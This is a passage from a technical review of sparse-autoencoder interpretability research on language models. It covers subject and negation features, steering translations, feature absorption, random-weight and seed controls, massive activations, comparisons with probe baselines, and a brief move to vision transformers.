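For example, let "actor" be (1, 2), "chef" (3, 1), subject (1, 0) and object (0, 1). With the actor as subject and the chef as object, the sum is a table with rows (1, 3) and (2, 1). Swapping the roles gives rows (3, 1) and (1, 2). Adding the two word vectors without positions gives (4, 3) in both cases.

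Zhang and McCoy used sentences of the form "the [subject] will [verb] the [object]", with 77 occupations and five verbs. This gives 77 + 5 + 77 = 159 pairings of a word and a position, such as "actor as subject". They recorded the activation at the full stop in three language models and the sentence vectors from three models built to represent whole texts. They then compared SAE features with the known pairings.

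Zhang and McCoy score a feature's quality as the probability that it is more active on a sentence with the pairing than on one without it. Ordinary TopK SAEs scored 94% to 98% on the three language models and 73% to 93% on the other three models. They also built SAEs directly from the formula, with one feature per pairing, and these scored between 95% and nearly 100% on all six models.

On this test, a feature with a quality of 94% can rank sentences well and still have low precision, because each pairing is rare. For example, an occupation is the subject of about 13 sentences in 1,000. If 6% of the other 987 sentences activate the feature more strongly than a typical correct sentence does, there are about 59 false cases for 13 true ones.

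The success of the constructed SAEs suggests that "actor as subject" and "actor as object", which an ordinary SAE lists as two unrelated features, have a part in common. In the formula, both use the same word vector, and "actor as subject" shares its position vector with "chef as subject". The 159 pairings thus need only 82 word vectors and three position vectors. In a separate experiment, the formula also worked for pairings that Zhang and McCoy had left out when fitting it, which supports the idea that the pairings share parts.

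If this is right, a model can represent subjecthood without a feature that means only "subject". The structure would be in the relations between features for particular words, and labelling features one at a time would miss it. This might help explain why Solinsky and Pakhomov found no clear marker of the subject when they studied agreement, although their test concerned the query vectors of one attention head.

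The sentences limit this conclusion. They all have a subject, so a general subject feature would be equally active on all of them, and an SAE could absorb it into its constant term. The subject is also always the second word, so "position" here could mean word order instead of grammatical role. Passive sentences would separate the two, since "the chef" is the subject of "the chef will be seen by the actor" but is still the person seen. Zhang and McCoy used passives in an activation patching experiment but not in the SAE test.

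## Negation features, 2025 to 2026

Negation raises the same question as the subject of a sentence: does a model have one feature for it, or does it build the meaning anew from the words in each sentence? In "We will not finish the chapter tonight", a "negation feature" could track any of three things:

- the marker, which is the word "not" itself;
- the negated context, meaning words inside the negated clause, such as "finish" and "chapter";
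- the reversed meaning, that the chapter will still be incomplete at the end of the night.

Some sentences can distinguish a feature for negation markers from a feature for reversed meaning. "We will not only finish the chapter tonight" contains "not" but says that the chapter will be finished, so only the marker feature should fire. "We will fail to finish the chapter tonight" has no "not" but means almost the same as "We will not finish the chapter tonight", so only the reversed-meaning feature should fire.

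The model reads "not" before "finish", so it can represent the reversed meaning only at "finish" or later. The 2023 feature for the apostrophe in "don't" would at best be a marker feature for a few contractions.

### A negation direction from minimal pairs

The most thorough test so far is *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (October 2026), by Giang Son Nguyen and colleagues. They had six open models translate sentences, and tried to switch the translations between affirmative and negative by changing the models' activations. The models were three sizes of Gemma 3, two Qwen models and Llama-3.1-8B.

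A language model wrote 350 minimal pairs each in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. One English pair is "We will not finish the chapter tonight" and the same sentence without "not". The pairs in each language use a single form of negation, such as "ne ... pas" in French and "không" in Vietnamese. The English sentences all use "be" or a verb such as "will" or "can", which can be negated by adding only "not", whereas "We finished" would become "We did not finish".

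Nguyen and colleagues used 150 pairs per language to find a direction, 100 to choose settings and 100 for the final test. No predicate appears in more than one group, so a direction tied to particular verbs would do badly on the test.

To find the direction, they ran a model on both sentences of each pair and recorded the residual stream at the negated word, here "finish". They then averaged the differences:

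d = (1/N) Σ (h_neg − h_pos)

N is 150, and h_neg and h_pos are the activations from the negative and affirmative sentences. Both sentences contain "finish", so the subtraction cancels most of what the word contributes on its own. Averaging over many verbs and adjectives then leaves the shift that negation usually produces. Nguyen and colleagues also tried the activation at the full stop, but the one at the negated word worked best in all six models.

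The steering step adds a multiple of this direction at one layer:

h′ = h + αd

A positive α should add negation and a negative α should remove it. The researchers tried magnitudes of 2, 4 and 6, and applied the shift to every token of the source sentence, but not to the instructions or the translation. This is a much larger change than a real "not" makes. In natural text, the average shift at "finish" is d, while steering shifts every source token by two to six times d, including "We", which comes before "not".

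A flip counts as successful only if it meets four conditions:

- the translation has the intended polarity;
- it is in the requested language;
- it is not degenerate, for instance by repeating one word;
- apart from polarity, it keeps the content.

For the last condition, they compare the steered translation with the model's normal translation of the opposite sentence. If they add negation to "We will finish the chapter tonight", the steered translation must contain a negation marker and resemble the model's normal translation of "We will not finish the chapter tonight". They measure resemblance by the overlap of character sequences, which must score at least 30 out of 100. They leave out sentences whose polarity the model gets wrong without steering.

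That threshold is low, but human judges agreed with the automatic test on 96.5% of 800 outputs from Gemma-3-4B. In 27 of the 28 disagreements, the test rejected a flip that the judge accepted.

In the median of five attempts, random directions of the same length, used as a control, removed negation from up to 8% of sentences but never added it in any model or language. Disturbing a model can apparently make it drop a "not" but not insert one, so success at adding negation is more convincing than success at removing it.

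### From the direction to single features

Public SAEs were available for three of the models. To find candidate features, Nguyen and colleagues compared each feature's average strength at the negated word in negative and affirmative sentences:

δ_f = μ_neg,f − μ_pos,f

They ranked features by this difference on English sentences and combined the directions of the top ten at each layer, weighting each by its δ. They kept the layers where steering with all ten worked, which left 20 to 50 candidate features per model. They then tested these features one at a time and chose the one that worked best on English.

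Only a small share of the candidate features strongly controlled polarity. A feature can therefore be more active on negated sentences even if its direction can't be used to reverse their polarity.

To compare a feature with the mean-difference direction, which they call dense because it is not limited to a few features, they matched the size of the push:

|α_SAE| = |α| × ‖d‖ / ‖d_SAE‖

For a single feature, d_SAE is δ times the feature's direction. In a made-up example, d has length 5 and α is 4, so the dense push has length 20. For a feature with a δ of 0.8 and a direction of length 1, α_SAE must be 25 to give a push of the same length. If δ were 0.1, α_SAE would have to be 200.

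How strongly a feature responds to negation affects its rank but not how strongly the experiment pushes it. This makes the comparison of directions fair. It also means the push may be many times larger than anything the feature contributes in ordinary text.

The table gives the percentage of successful flips on the test sentences, by the language of the source sentence.

| Model | Source language | Adding, dense | Adding, one feature | Removing, dense | Removing, one feature |
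|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | English | 98.0 | 96.0 | 88.0 | 91.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Vietnamese | 83.0 | 91.0 | 95.9 | 95.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | French | 92.0 | 97.0 | 94.0 | 95.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Chinese | 99.0 | 95.0 | 97.9 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | English | 98.0 | 97.0 | 93.0 | 95.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Vietnamese | 97.0 | 93.0 | 93.9 | 93.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | French | 95.0 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 |
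| Qwen3.5-9B | Chinese | 99.0 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 97.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 94.9 | 83.8 | 91.0 | 91.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Vietnamese | 86.0 | 72.0 | 74.5 | 57.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | French | 87.0 | 87.0 | 95.0 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chinese | 95.0 | 90.0 | 95.8 | 82.3 |

In Gemma and Qwen, a single feature steers about as well as the dense direction, even though the researchers chose the feature using only English and each language had its own dense direction. The two methods used different layers (in Gemma, layer 4 for the feature and layer 10 for the dense direction), so small differences in the table mean little. Benchmarks give conflicting results on whether single features steer this well in general.

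### What the three features fire on

Nguyen and colleagues then counted the tokens on which each feature fired in the 150 negative and 150 affirmative sentences they had used to find the direction. These are the most informative counts for English:

| Feature | Firings in negative / affirmative sentences | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 4, no. 331 | "not" 132/0, "cannot" 18/0, "the" 23/3 | Negation markers |
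| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 13, no. 12611 | full stop 83/0, "the" 19/0, "read" 5/0 | Words in negated contexts |
| Qwen3.5-9B, layer 10, no. 43677 | "not" 132/0, full stop 107/0, "the" 37/0 | Both |

The Gemma feature fired on all 150 markers in the English sentences, because each was "not" or "cannot". It also fired on every "không" in the Vietnamese sentences and every "pas" in the French ones. In "We will not finish the chapter tonight", it should fire on "not", while the Llama feature would be more likely to fire on "the" or the full stop. Activity at the full stop resembles the way models store the sentiment of a phrase at the punctuation that follows it.

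The features don't always match their labels. In Vietnamese, the Gemma feature fired on "tôi" ("I") 44 times in negative sentences and 44 times in affirmative ones. In Chinese, it fired on the word for "very" 41 times in affirmative sentences. That word often comes before an adjective, where the negation marker would otherwise go, so the feature may respond partly to position. The counts may include weak firings.

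None of these results isolates a feature for reversed meaning. Every negative sentence in the set has an explicit marker, so the marker, the negated context and the reversed meaning always occur together.

The closest evidence concerns the dense direction. Models translated 44 of the negated Chinese sentences with a word such as "unwilling" instead of a separate "not". Subtracting the direction reversed the meaning of 30 of these translations. For example, "We are unwilling to participate" became "We want to participate". Subtracting the direction therefore does more than delete the word "not" from the output. But the Chinese sentences still had an explicit negation marker, and steering may have worked by preventing the model from detecting that marker.

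### Transfer to other languages

A negation direction from one language usually works in the others. Across all six models, the English direction added negation in 48% to 100% of sentences and removed it in 77% to 99%, but Llama's French direction removed negation from only 43% of English sentences.

The directions from different languages are clearly related but not identical, with cosine similarities between 0.48 and 0.82. For Gemma-3-4B, the average similarity first appeared to be 0.96. Nguyen and colleagues traced this to one residual stream coordinate with very large values, which made up about 90% of each direction's squared length. Without that coordinate, the average similarity was 0.64. Removing it from the steering direction hardly changed the flip rates.

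The English direction and the features chosen using only English also worked on Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian. The single features in Gemma and Qwen succeeded in at least 86.9% of cases, and Llama's in at least 77.2%.

Single features removed negation in at least 91.6% of cases on 216 longer sentences adapted from a translation benchmark. Llama's feature was less successful at adding negation, succeeding in 67.9% of cases for French and 62.9% for Chinese. A language model judged these translations, and human checks suggest it slightly overcounted successes.

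This seems to disagree with *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025). According to Nguyen and colleagues, that study found features associated with negation, but languages shared them only weakly, and it did not test their causal role. The earlier study does name negation as an exception, for which the amount of overlap differed between its two models. It steered translations for tense, gender and number, but not for negation.

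Brinkmann and colleagues ablated features and measured the effect on classifiers that predict grammatical properties from the activations, but noticed that a feature with a large effect on a classifier does not always change the model's output. Nguyen and colleagues' description is therefore fair on the question of whether negation features affect translation.

The two results can both be true. Brinkmann and colleagues compared each language's 32 most influential features to see how much they overlap, but transfer requires only one shared part that is strong enough. Two languages could have mostly different lists and still share one feature whose direction reverses polarity.

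### How "not" leads to a different answer

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied how models complete prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", where the model has to find an answer that fits the negated description. This requires more than translating "We will not finish the chapter tonight", where the model mainly has to preserve the negation. The study used 648 pairs of prompts, in which the affirmative version has "indeed" in place of "not".

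Llama-3.1-8B gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one on 95.2% of the affirmative prompts but only 50.5% of the negative ones. Even so, changing "indeed" to "not" shifted the relative probabilities in the right direction in 97.4% of pairs. Zhou and colleagues found that attention in later layers promoted answers such as "frog", which are associated with "amphibian", whether or not the prompt negated it. When they restricted attention in those layers so that each token could attend only to itself and the first token, accuracy on negative prompts rose to 67.8%.

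They describe the mechanism that handles negation correctly as a series of steps:

1. Attention in the early layers carries information about "not" to the negated word. By layer 4, a simple classifier can tell from the activation at "amphibian" whether the prompt contains "not".
2. Attention in the middle layers, around layer 14 of Llama, carries the combined information to the end of the prompt. Restricting attention there sharply lowers accuracy.
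3. The output of this attention promotes words that fit the negated meaning, such as "solid" for "not gas" and "America" for "not in Asia".
4. The same output also suppresses words for the original meaning, though less often.
5. Later MLP layers turn the result into an answer.

For steps 3 and 4, Zhou and colleagues converted each attention output into scores for the vocabulary. A language model then looked for related words among the ten highest and ten lowest scores. It found promoted words that fit the negated meaning in more than 80% of examples, and suppressed words related to the original meaning in more than 30%. This criterion is lenient because an example counts if any of nine layers has a match, which gives up to 90 words that could fit. But the matches peak at layer 14, close to where restricting attention does the most damage, which chance would not explain.

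For step 5, the researchers used SAEs on the later MLP outputs and examined about 50 features for each of roughly 20 prompts. They found 13 features that made sense, spread across eight prompts. One, for "not gases at room temperature", promotes "metal" and "silver". Another, for operating systems that are not open source, promotes "Windows" and ".exe". In the remaining prompts, the features were unintelligible or the important part was in the SAE's reconstruction error.

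These look like features for metals and for Windows, so there is no reason to expect them to fire on a sentence about an unfinished chapter. There may therefore be no general feature for reversed meaning, because that meaning depends on what the sentence negates. For example, the opposite of "gas" has little in common with the opposite of "in Asia".

If so, averaging over 150 different predicates would remove most of the reversed meaning and keep what all the pairs share, which is the signal that "not" is present. The direction and features found by Nguyen and colleagues would then belong mainly to the first step. The Llama feature is consistent with this, since it fires on words after the marker, where attention should already have brought the signal. It offers only limited support, however, because one study used translation and an instruction-tuned model, and the other used sentence completion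 and the base model.

### Does the model use the features?

A high flip rate does not show that the model relies on the feature when it translates an ordinary sentence. For example, the Llama feature rarely fires on Vietnamese, and the tokens listed for it account for only five firings in 150 negative sentences. Yet subtracting its direction removed negation from 57.1% of Vietnamese test sentences. In most of these, the feature was probably not on, so the subtraction cannot have worked by switching it off. The subtraction must instead have pushed the activations along a direction that later layers respond to, whether or not this feature normally supplies the signal.

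Ablation would be a better test. For "We will not finish the chapter tonight", one would set the Gemma feature to zero at "not", change nothing else, and have the model translate the sentence into French. If the translation lost its "ne ... pas", the negation depended on the feature. Ablating other features of similar strength should have no such effect. Nguyen and colleagues' removal experiment differs because it subtracts a large, fixed amount from every token, including those where the feature is inactive.

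If the translation kept its negation, the model might still use the feature alongside others that carry the same information. Ablating progressively larger groups of features could show how many the model can lose before it mistranslates.

Patching would test whether the feature's natural strength is enough to add negation. For the Llama feature, one could copy its strengths at "finish" and the following tokens from the negative sentence to the affirmative one. The Gemma feature is harder to patch because the affirmative sentence has no token to match "not". Adding "indeed", as Zhou and colleagues do, solves this problem because every token in "We will indeed finish the chapter tonight" has a counterpart in the negative sentence.

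Tests of how a model handles negation need more than one kind of text. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) ablated attention heads in GPT-2 small. The model became less sensitive to negation on the team's own sentences but slightly more sensitive on an outside dataset.

Testing prefixes such as "un-" and verbs such as "fail", which Nguyen and colleagues leave to future work, would also help to show what a feature represents. If ablating the Gemma feature removed the negation from "will not finish" but left "will fail to finish" intact, that feature would be a marker feature that the model uses. If the Llama feature also fired after "fail to", and ablating it there changed the translation, that feature would represent something broader than the grammar of "not".

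## Baselines and controls, 2024 to 2026

Many features don't fire everywhere their property occurs, although the ablation tests proposed for negation assume that they do. An SAE can also produce features that are easy to describe but reveal little about what the model learned. From 2024 onwards, researchers tested for both problems and compared SAEs with simpler methods that do the same tasks.

### Why a feature misses some of its cases

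In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied the first letter of a word, a property with clear right answers. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the residual stream at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe and picked the SAE feature whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's.

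No SAE matched the probes. In layer 3, feature 6510 looks like a detector of words that begin with "s", with an F1 of 0.81. But it does not activate on "short", even though the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Feature 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word, activates instead.

Feature 1085 also carries the information about the letter, an example of what the researchers call feature absorption. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "s" direction to the residual stream. Ablating it on "short" reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than ablating any other feature. When the researchers removed the probe's direction from feature 1085 before ablating it, the ablation no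 longer had a significant effect.

The sparsity penalty explains why feature absorption happens. Let p be the direction for "starts with s" and c the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation at "short" is p + c. With one feature for each direction, both features activate with a strength of 1, so the L1 penalty is 2. If the word feature instead points along (p + c)/√2 and the letter feature stays off, the word feature alone can reconstruct the activation equally well with a strength of √2, or about 1.41, which lowers the penalty. In a TopK SAE, the same arrangement frees one of the k active feature slots.

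Chanin and colleagues reproduced feature absorption with four artificial properties. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, it absorbed the general property into the specific one.

"A Is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE it tested on a language model, more often in wider and sparser ones. Its measure probably undercounts absorption, because it ignores cases in which the main feature fires weakly or several features share the absorbed property. The measure also stops working after layer 17, where attention has already moved information about the word's first letter to a later token.

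Grammar has many pairs of this kind. "Children" is always plural, so a feature for that word can absorb the plural direction, and the general plural feature then does not activate on it. Common words are the most likely to have their own features. If an SAE absorbed the plural direction into its features for 30 common nouns that make up 40% of plural nouns in running text, the general feature's recall could not exceed 60%, even if it worked on thousands of other nouns. Ablating the general feature in "The children" would leave "are" as likely as before, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model does not use the plural direction for agreement.

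Solinsky and Pakhomov found eight plural features in Pythia-70M, each of which misses many plurals. Absorption may partly explain this, though feature splitting would look similar. The Gemma negation feature showed no such gap on its English test sentences, where it fired on "cannot" as reliably as on "not". The argument for absorption is weaker for sentiment, because "great" is usually positive but not in "a great disappointment", so a feature for the word cannot always substitute for a feature for positive sentiment.

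### Models with random weights

A feature can also have a good description without reflecting anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (earlier titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*), Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In some copies they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping each weight matrix's mean and variance. In others they randomized everything except the trained embeddings. They also used Pythia as it was before its first training step.

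In the control, the trained model received a new random vector for every token, so no word had the same embedding twice. A language model then described 100 features from each SAE. To score each description, it read passages with certain tokens marked and judged whether the feature fired on those tokens.

In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In small models such as Pythia-70M, however, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones.

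A random network still gives each word a consistent vector, and most words are absent from most text, so the input already has the sparse structure that SAEs are designed to extract. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve this structure or even add to it. They use toy models to show that both are plausible, but do not establish the cause.

The trained and random models did differ in how many distinct tokens each feature responds to. The researchers measured this with entropy:

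H = −Σ pₜ ln pₜ

A feature's token entropy is −Σ pₜ ln pₜ, where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation, across its strongest examples, that falls on token t. A feature that fires only on "not" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on "not", "never", "no" and "without" has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models. In the random models it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way, which suggests that their features mostly follow single tokens. High entropy alone does not show that a feature is abstract, since the control also had high entropy.

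A negation feature that fires on "not" proves little by itself, because an SAE trained on a random network could also learn one. The Gemma feature is stronger evidence because it also fires on French "pas" and Vietnamese "không", and a random network would not be expected to group these words. The Llama feature, which often fires on the full stop after a negated clause, is less clear evidence. Random attention still mixes earlier tokens into later ones, so it could leave a trace of "not" at the full stop. Training an SAE on a copy of Llama with random weights would show whether such a feature appears there too.

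### Changing only the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and the same data in the same order, varying only the random initialization. They matched the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

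By this test, two SAEs with 32,768 features on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features had good descriptions, so they are not simply noise, although on average they were harder to describe than shared ones. One unmatched feature, for definite articles and similar words in legal and formal text, had a description that scored 0.91 out of 1. Its closest partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.27 and seemed to respond to punctuation and short connecting words. In contrast, a feature for adverbs of frequency, such as "often" and "sometimes", had a partner with a similarity of 0.97. Paulo and Belrose chose these examples for their contrast, so the examples do not show which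 kinds of grammatical feature usually recur.

The researchers concluded that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way but does not find every feature the model uses. If one SAE has no negation feature, another trained on the same activations might have one.

In these experiments, longer training increased the overlap in features between SAEs, while larger dictionaries and more simultaneously active features reduced it. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an even stronger effect of sparsity. After training on a billion tokens, about 64% of features were stable when the number of active features, k, was 64, about 56% when it was 128, and almost none when it was 256. Six statistics from a single training run predicted feature stability with an AUROC of 0.869, where 0.5 is chance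 and 1 is perfect. Researchers could therefore flag features that are probably unstable without training a second SAE.

Instability also seems to affect the less important features most. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that stable features carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text, while unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface forms. Together, though, the unstable features tend to cover the same region of activation space in each run, much as two different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. A model could therefore represent a property consistently even though no single feature for it recurs across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues also built more stable SAEs by pooling features from several runs, with no loss of explained variance.

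### Massive activations and the agreement experiment

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured the stability of features across runs after ranking them by how much ablating each one harmed the model's predictions. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 highest-ranked features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

They traced this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at certain tokens, often the first. (One such coordinate had inflated the similarity between negation directions in Gemma-3-4B.) Because of these values, a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models they studied.

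A TopK SAE can reconstruct such a direction in many ways. Suppose the direction is (1, 0) and the activation is (10, 0). One feature along (1, 0) with a strength of 10 reconstructs the activation. So do two features along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with a strength of 8.33, because their second coordinates cancel. Ablating the first of these two leaves (5, −6.67), which has a large second coordinate that the original activation lacked. The ablation can therefore damage the model badly even though neither feature represents anything useful on its own.

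An L1 penalty would favour the single feature because its strength of 10 is lower than the pair's total of 16.7. This fits the finding that the 50 most important features in GPT-2 recurred 5.5% of the time in TopK SAEs and 100% of the time in SAEs with an L1 penalty. However, an L1 penalty also causes shrinkage, where the SAE underestimates feature strengths, so neither design is better in every respect.

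Massive activations also make reconstructions look better than they are. If w is the share of variance along the dominant direction, then:

error outside that direction ≈ reported error / (1 − w)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 99.888%, which leaves 0.112% of the variance. The reported error is 0.037%, so the SAE misses about 33% of that remainder. The missed part could easily contain information about grammar or sentiment.

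Delisle and Tan propose two corrections. One removes the dominant direction before training the SAE and adds it back to the reconstruction. The other keeps the existing SAE but excludes from the ranking any features that point partly along that direction.

They tested both on subject-verb agreement. They built 32,000 prompts from ten sentence templates, 40 subject nouns and 20 distracting nouns, with each noun in the singular and plural. For each SAE, they took the 50 features whose ablation did the most damage on Wikipedia text and selected the five that best shifted the verb. They then replaced these features' strengths with those from a prompt whose subject had the opposite number. An edit counted as a success if it made the model switch between "is" and "are", and the model did not switch when the strengths came from a prompt in which only the distracting noun had changed. The table gives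 the percentage of successes on 264 to 512 test prompts per model.

| Model | Original ranking | Corrected ranking, same SAE | Retrained SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0 | 9.0 | 7.1 |
| Pythia-160M | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0 | 31.9 | 37.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.1 |

The original and corrected rankings use the same SAE, so Pythia-1.4B's agreement features were already in the dictionary but had been ranked too low to be selected. Gemma, which has the weakest dominant direction in the table, did not need the correction. A single feature did almost as well as five, with success rates of 31.8% in Pythia-1.4B under the corrected ranking and 64.5% in Gemma. When the researchers replaced the selected features with their closest matches from another run, the success rates after correction changed by less than half a percentage point, so these features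 are stable even if others in the dictionary are not.

The low success rates for GPT-2 and Qwen leave agreement mostly unexplained in those models. Weak edits may account for some of the shortfall, since doubling their strength raised success with the corrected ranking to 49% in GPT-2 and 47% in Qwen. Other relevant features may lie outside the top 50 or in other layers.

The circuits that Marks and colleagues built are probably less affected by this problem, because their estimate assigns an effect of zero to any feature that fires equally on the singular and plural prompts. The correction also made little difference to how well probes detected properties. On four classification tasks, including sentiment in film and product reviews, the scores of probes on 20 features from the standard and corrected SAEs differed by less than one point on average.

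### Probes, prompts and steering vectors

Researchers can also train a classifier for a known property directly on a model's activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues compared this approach with SAE-based classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a tweet expresses happiness. They trained one classifier on Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token and another on the SAE's features at the same token. The SAE classifier did not outperform the plain one, even with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels.

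Peng and colleagues explain this by noting that an SAE's code contains less information about a text than the original activation. This explanation is incomplete, because a sparse code could still make a property easier to learn from a few examples. That should have helped in the tests with scarce data and wrong labels.

*AxBench* (2025) tests both detection and steering. For detection, it used texts generated with and without each of 500 concepts. Four simpler detectors beat the SAE on Gemma-2-2B, including a linear classifier and a prompt that asks a language model whether the concept is present. For steering, it increased the feature that best predicted the concept, and a language model judged whether the answer was fluent, addressed the question and included the concept. Prompting and fine-tuning both did better. According to Peng and colleagues, these two sets of results led Google DeepMind's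 interpretability team to announce that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

The steering result seems to contradict the translation experiments on negation, in which one SAE feature often worked about as well as a mean-difference direction. One likely reason is that *AxBench* used the feature that best detects the concept, while Nguyen and colleagues kept the candidate that steered best. They also compared the feature with another direction, not with a prompt or a fine-tuned model.

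*Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the benchmark's conclusion, arguing that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. It applies the same ratings to two layers of Gemma-2-9b-it, with labels from Stack Exchange forums.

Better SAEs may also narrow the gap. Zhu and colleagues compared their signed AbsTopK features with the mean-difference method, which needs labelled data, at two layers each of Qwen3-4B and Gemma2-2B. On HarmBench, a safety test, AbsTopK scored between 1.0 point lower and 0.7 points higher than the mean-difference method, while ordinary TopK scored 1.0 to 3.0 points lower. AbsTopK also preserved general knowledge about as well as the mean-difference method. However, HarmBench tests only safety, and the comparison does not include prompting or fine-tuning.

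Improvement on one measure may not carry over to others. Delisle and Tan cite the SAEBench benchmark as evidence that more accurate reconstruction at a given sparsity does not reliably improve concept detection. They also cite 2026 work by Chanin, which found that several benchmark scores are noisy and that some scores do not track whether an SAE has recovered the true features of artificial data.

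### Searching for unknown properties

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that they apply only to tasks like detection and steering, where the researcher specifies the concept at the start. In other tasks the researcher is trying to find the concept, such as what predicts whether readers click on a headline, or what a model represents after it has written the first line of a poem. An SAE can help here because it supplies a list of candidates, whereas a probe requires someone to decide first what to look for.

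Researchers can specify sentiment, negation and grammatical number in advance, so the negative results apply to these properties. A probe is probably the better choice for someone who only wants to detect sentiment. But how a model handles such a property is often unknown. Marks and colleagues found through their SAE circuit that Pythia-70M uses many of the same features for "that" and "near" when either word comes between a subject and its verb, and they did not have to specify this overlap in advance.

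This defence also makes seed instability less damaging. A candidate from one SAE can be right even if another SAE lacks it, provided new data or an intervention confirms it. But one SAE's list of candidates will be incomplete, so a candidate's absence proves little. Discovery also needs baselines, because an SAE is not the only way to find such mechanisms. Yao and colleagues traced agreement through 18 ordinary neurons.

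### Reading a feature from the weights

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) study what a feature does rather than when it fires, starting with the weights. They multiply a feature's rebuilding direction by the model's output matrix to find which tokens the feature promotes, and compare its detecting direction with the embeddings to find which tokens activate it.

The researchers counted a feature as semantic if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings and its effect was concentrated on few tokens. One such feature in Gemma-2-9B promotes "positive", "favorable" and "triumphant", along with Spanish forms of "positive". On average, 24% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B met all three conditions for the tokens they promote. These shares depend on the cutoffs, which the researchers set at the median of one chosen layer. The spelling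 condition also makes it harder for features that promote a grammatical class to qualify, since plural verbs such as "are", "have" and "include" are spelled differently.

To check the method, Liu and Deng ablated semantic features on the prompts that activated them most. In 88% to 100% of pairs, ablating the semantic feature changed the score of its top token more than ablating a comparable feature at the same position did. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because they had selected the semantic features for their strong connection to particular tokens.

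Their results on attention may matter more for syntax. They used the weights to identify features that make a token attend to a few specific other tokens in the next layer. Ablating one of these features changed the token's attention by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as ablating a matched feature, depending on the test. In Gemma, attention scores between features were highest in the middle layers, where the share of semantic features was lowest.

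A feature that directs attention from a verb's position to its subject might fire on a mixture of words with no obvious theme and get a poor autointerpretability score, yet be essential to subject-verb agreement. One could look for such a feature by ablating the attention-directing features on phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet" and checking whether attention moves from "keys" to "cabinet".

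## From language models to vision models, 2024 to 2026

All the features described so far come from models that process text. From 2024 onwards, researchers also trained SAEs on models that process images, and they gave the language results as their reason. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, cite Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues for the claim that SAEs find monosemantic directions. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, describe SAEs as popular for language models but understudied for images. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, list the main language papers and then extend their approach to vision. (They count Yun and colleagues among the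 users of SAEs, although that team fitted its dictionary for BERT without an autoencoder.)

These vision researchers adopted sparse autoencoders and the general expectation that the features would be interpretable, but they did not build on any finding about sentiment, negation or syntax. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) comes closest to borrowing a specific finding. It looks for features tied to a position in the image, partly because earlier researchers had found position detectors in language models.

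### Patches, the class token and labels

A vision transformer cuts an image into a grid of square patches and treats each patch as a token. CLIP-ViT-B/32, the model that Joseph and colleagues studied, uses 49 patches and a class token, which corresponds to no part of the image and gathers information from all of it. Every token can attend to every other, as in BERT, so the activation at one patch can reflect the whole image.

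The grid sets the borders between patches regardless of what the image shows. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes an early feature that detects an L-shaped corner when it lies neatly within a patch, but not when the grid splits it between several. Bricken and colleagues had seen something similar in text, where the way the tokenizer merges digits shaped the features for base64.

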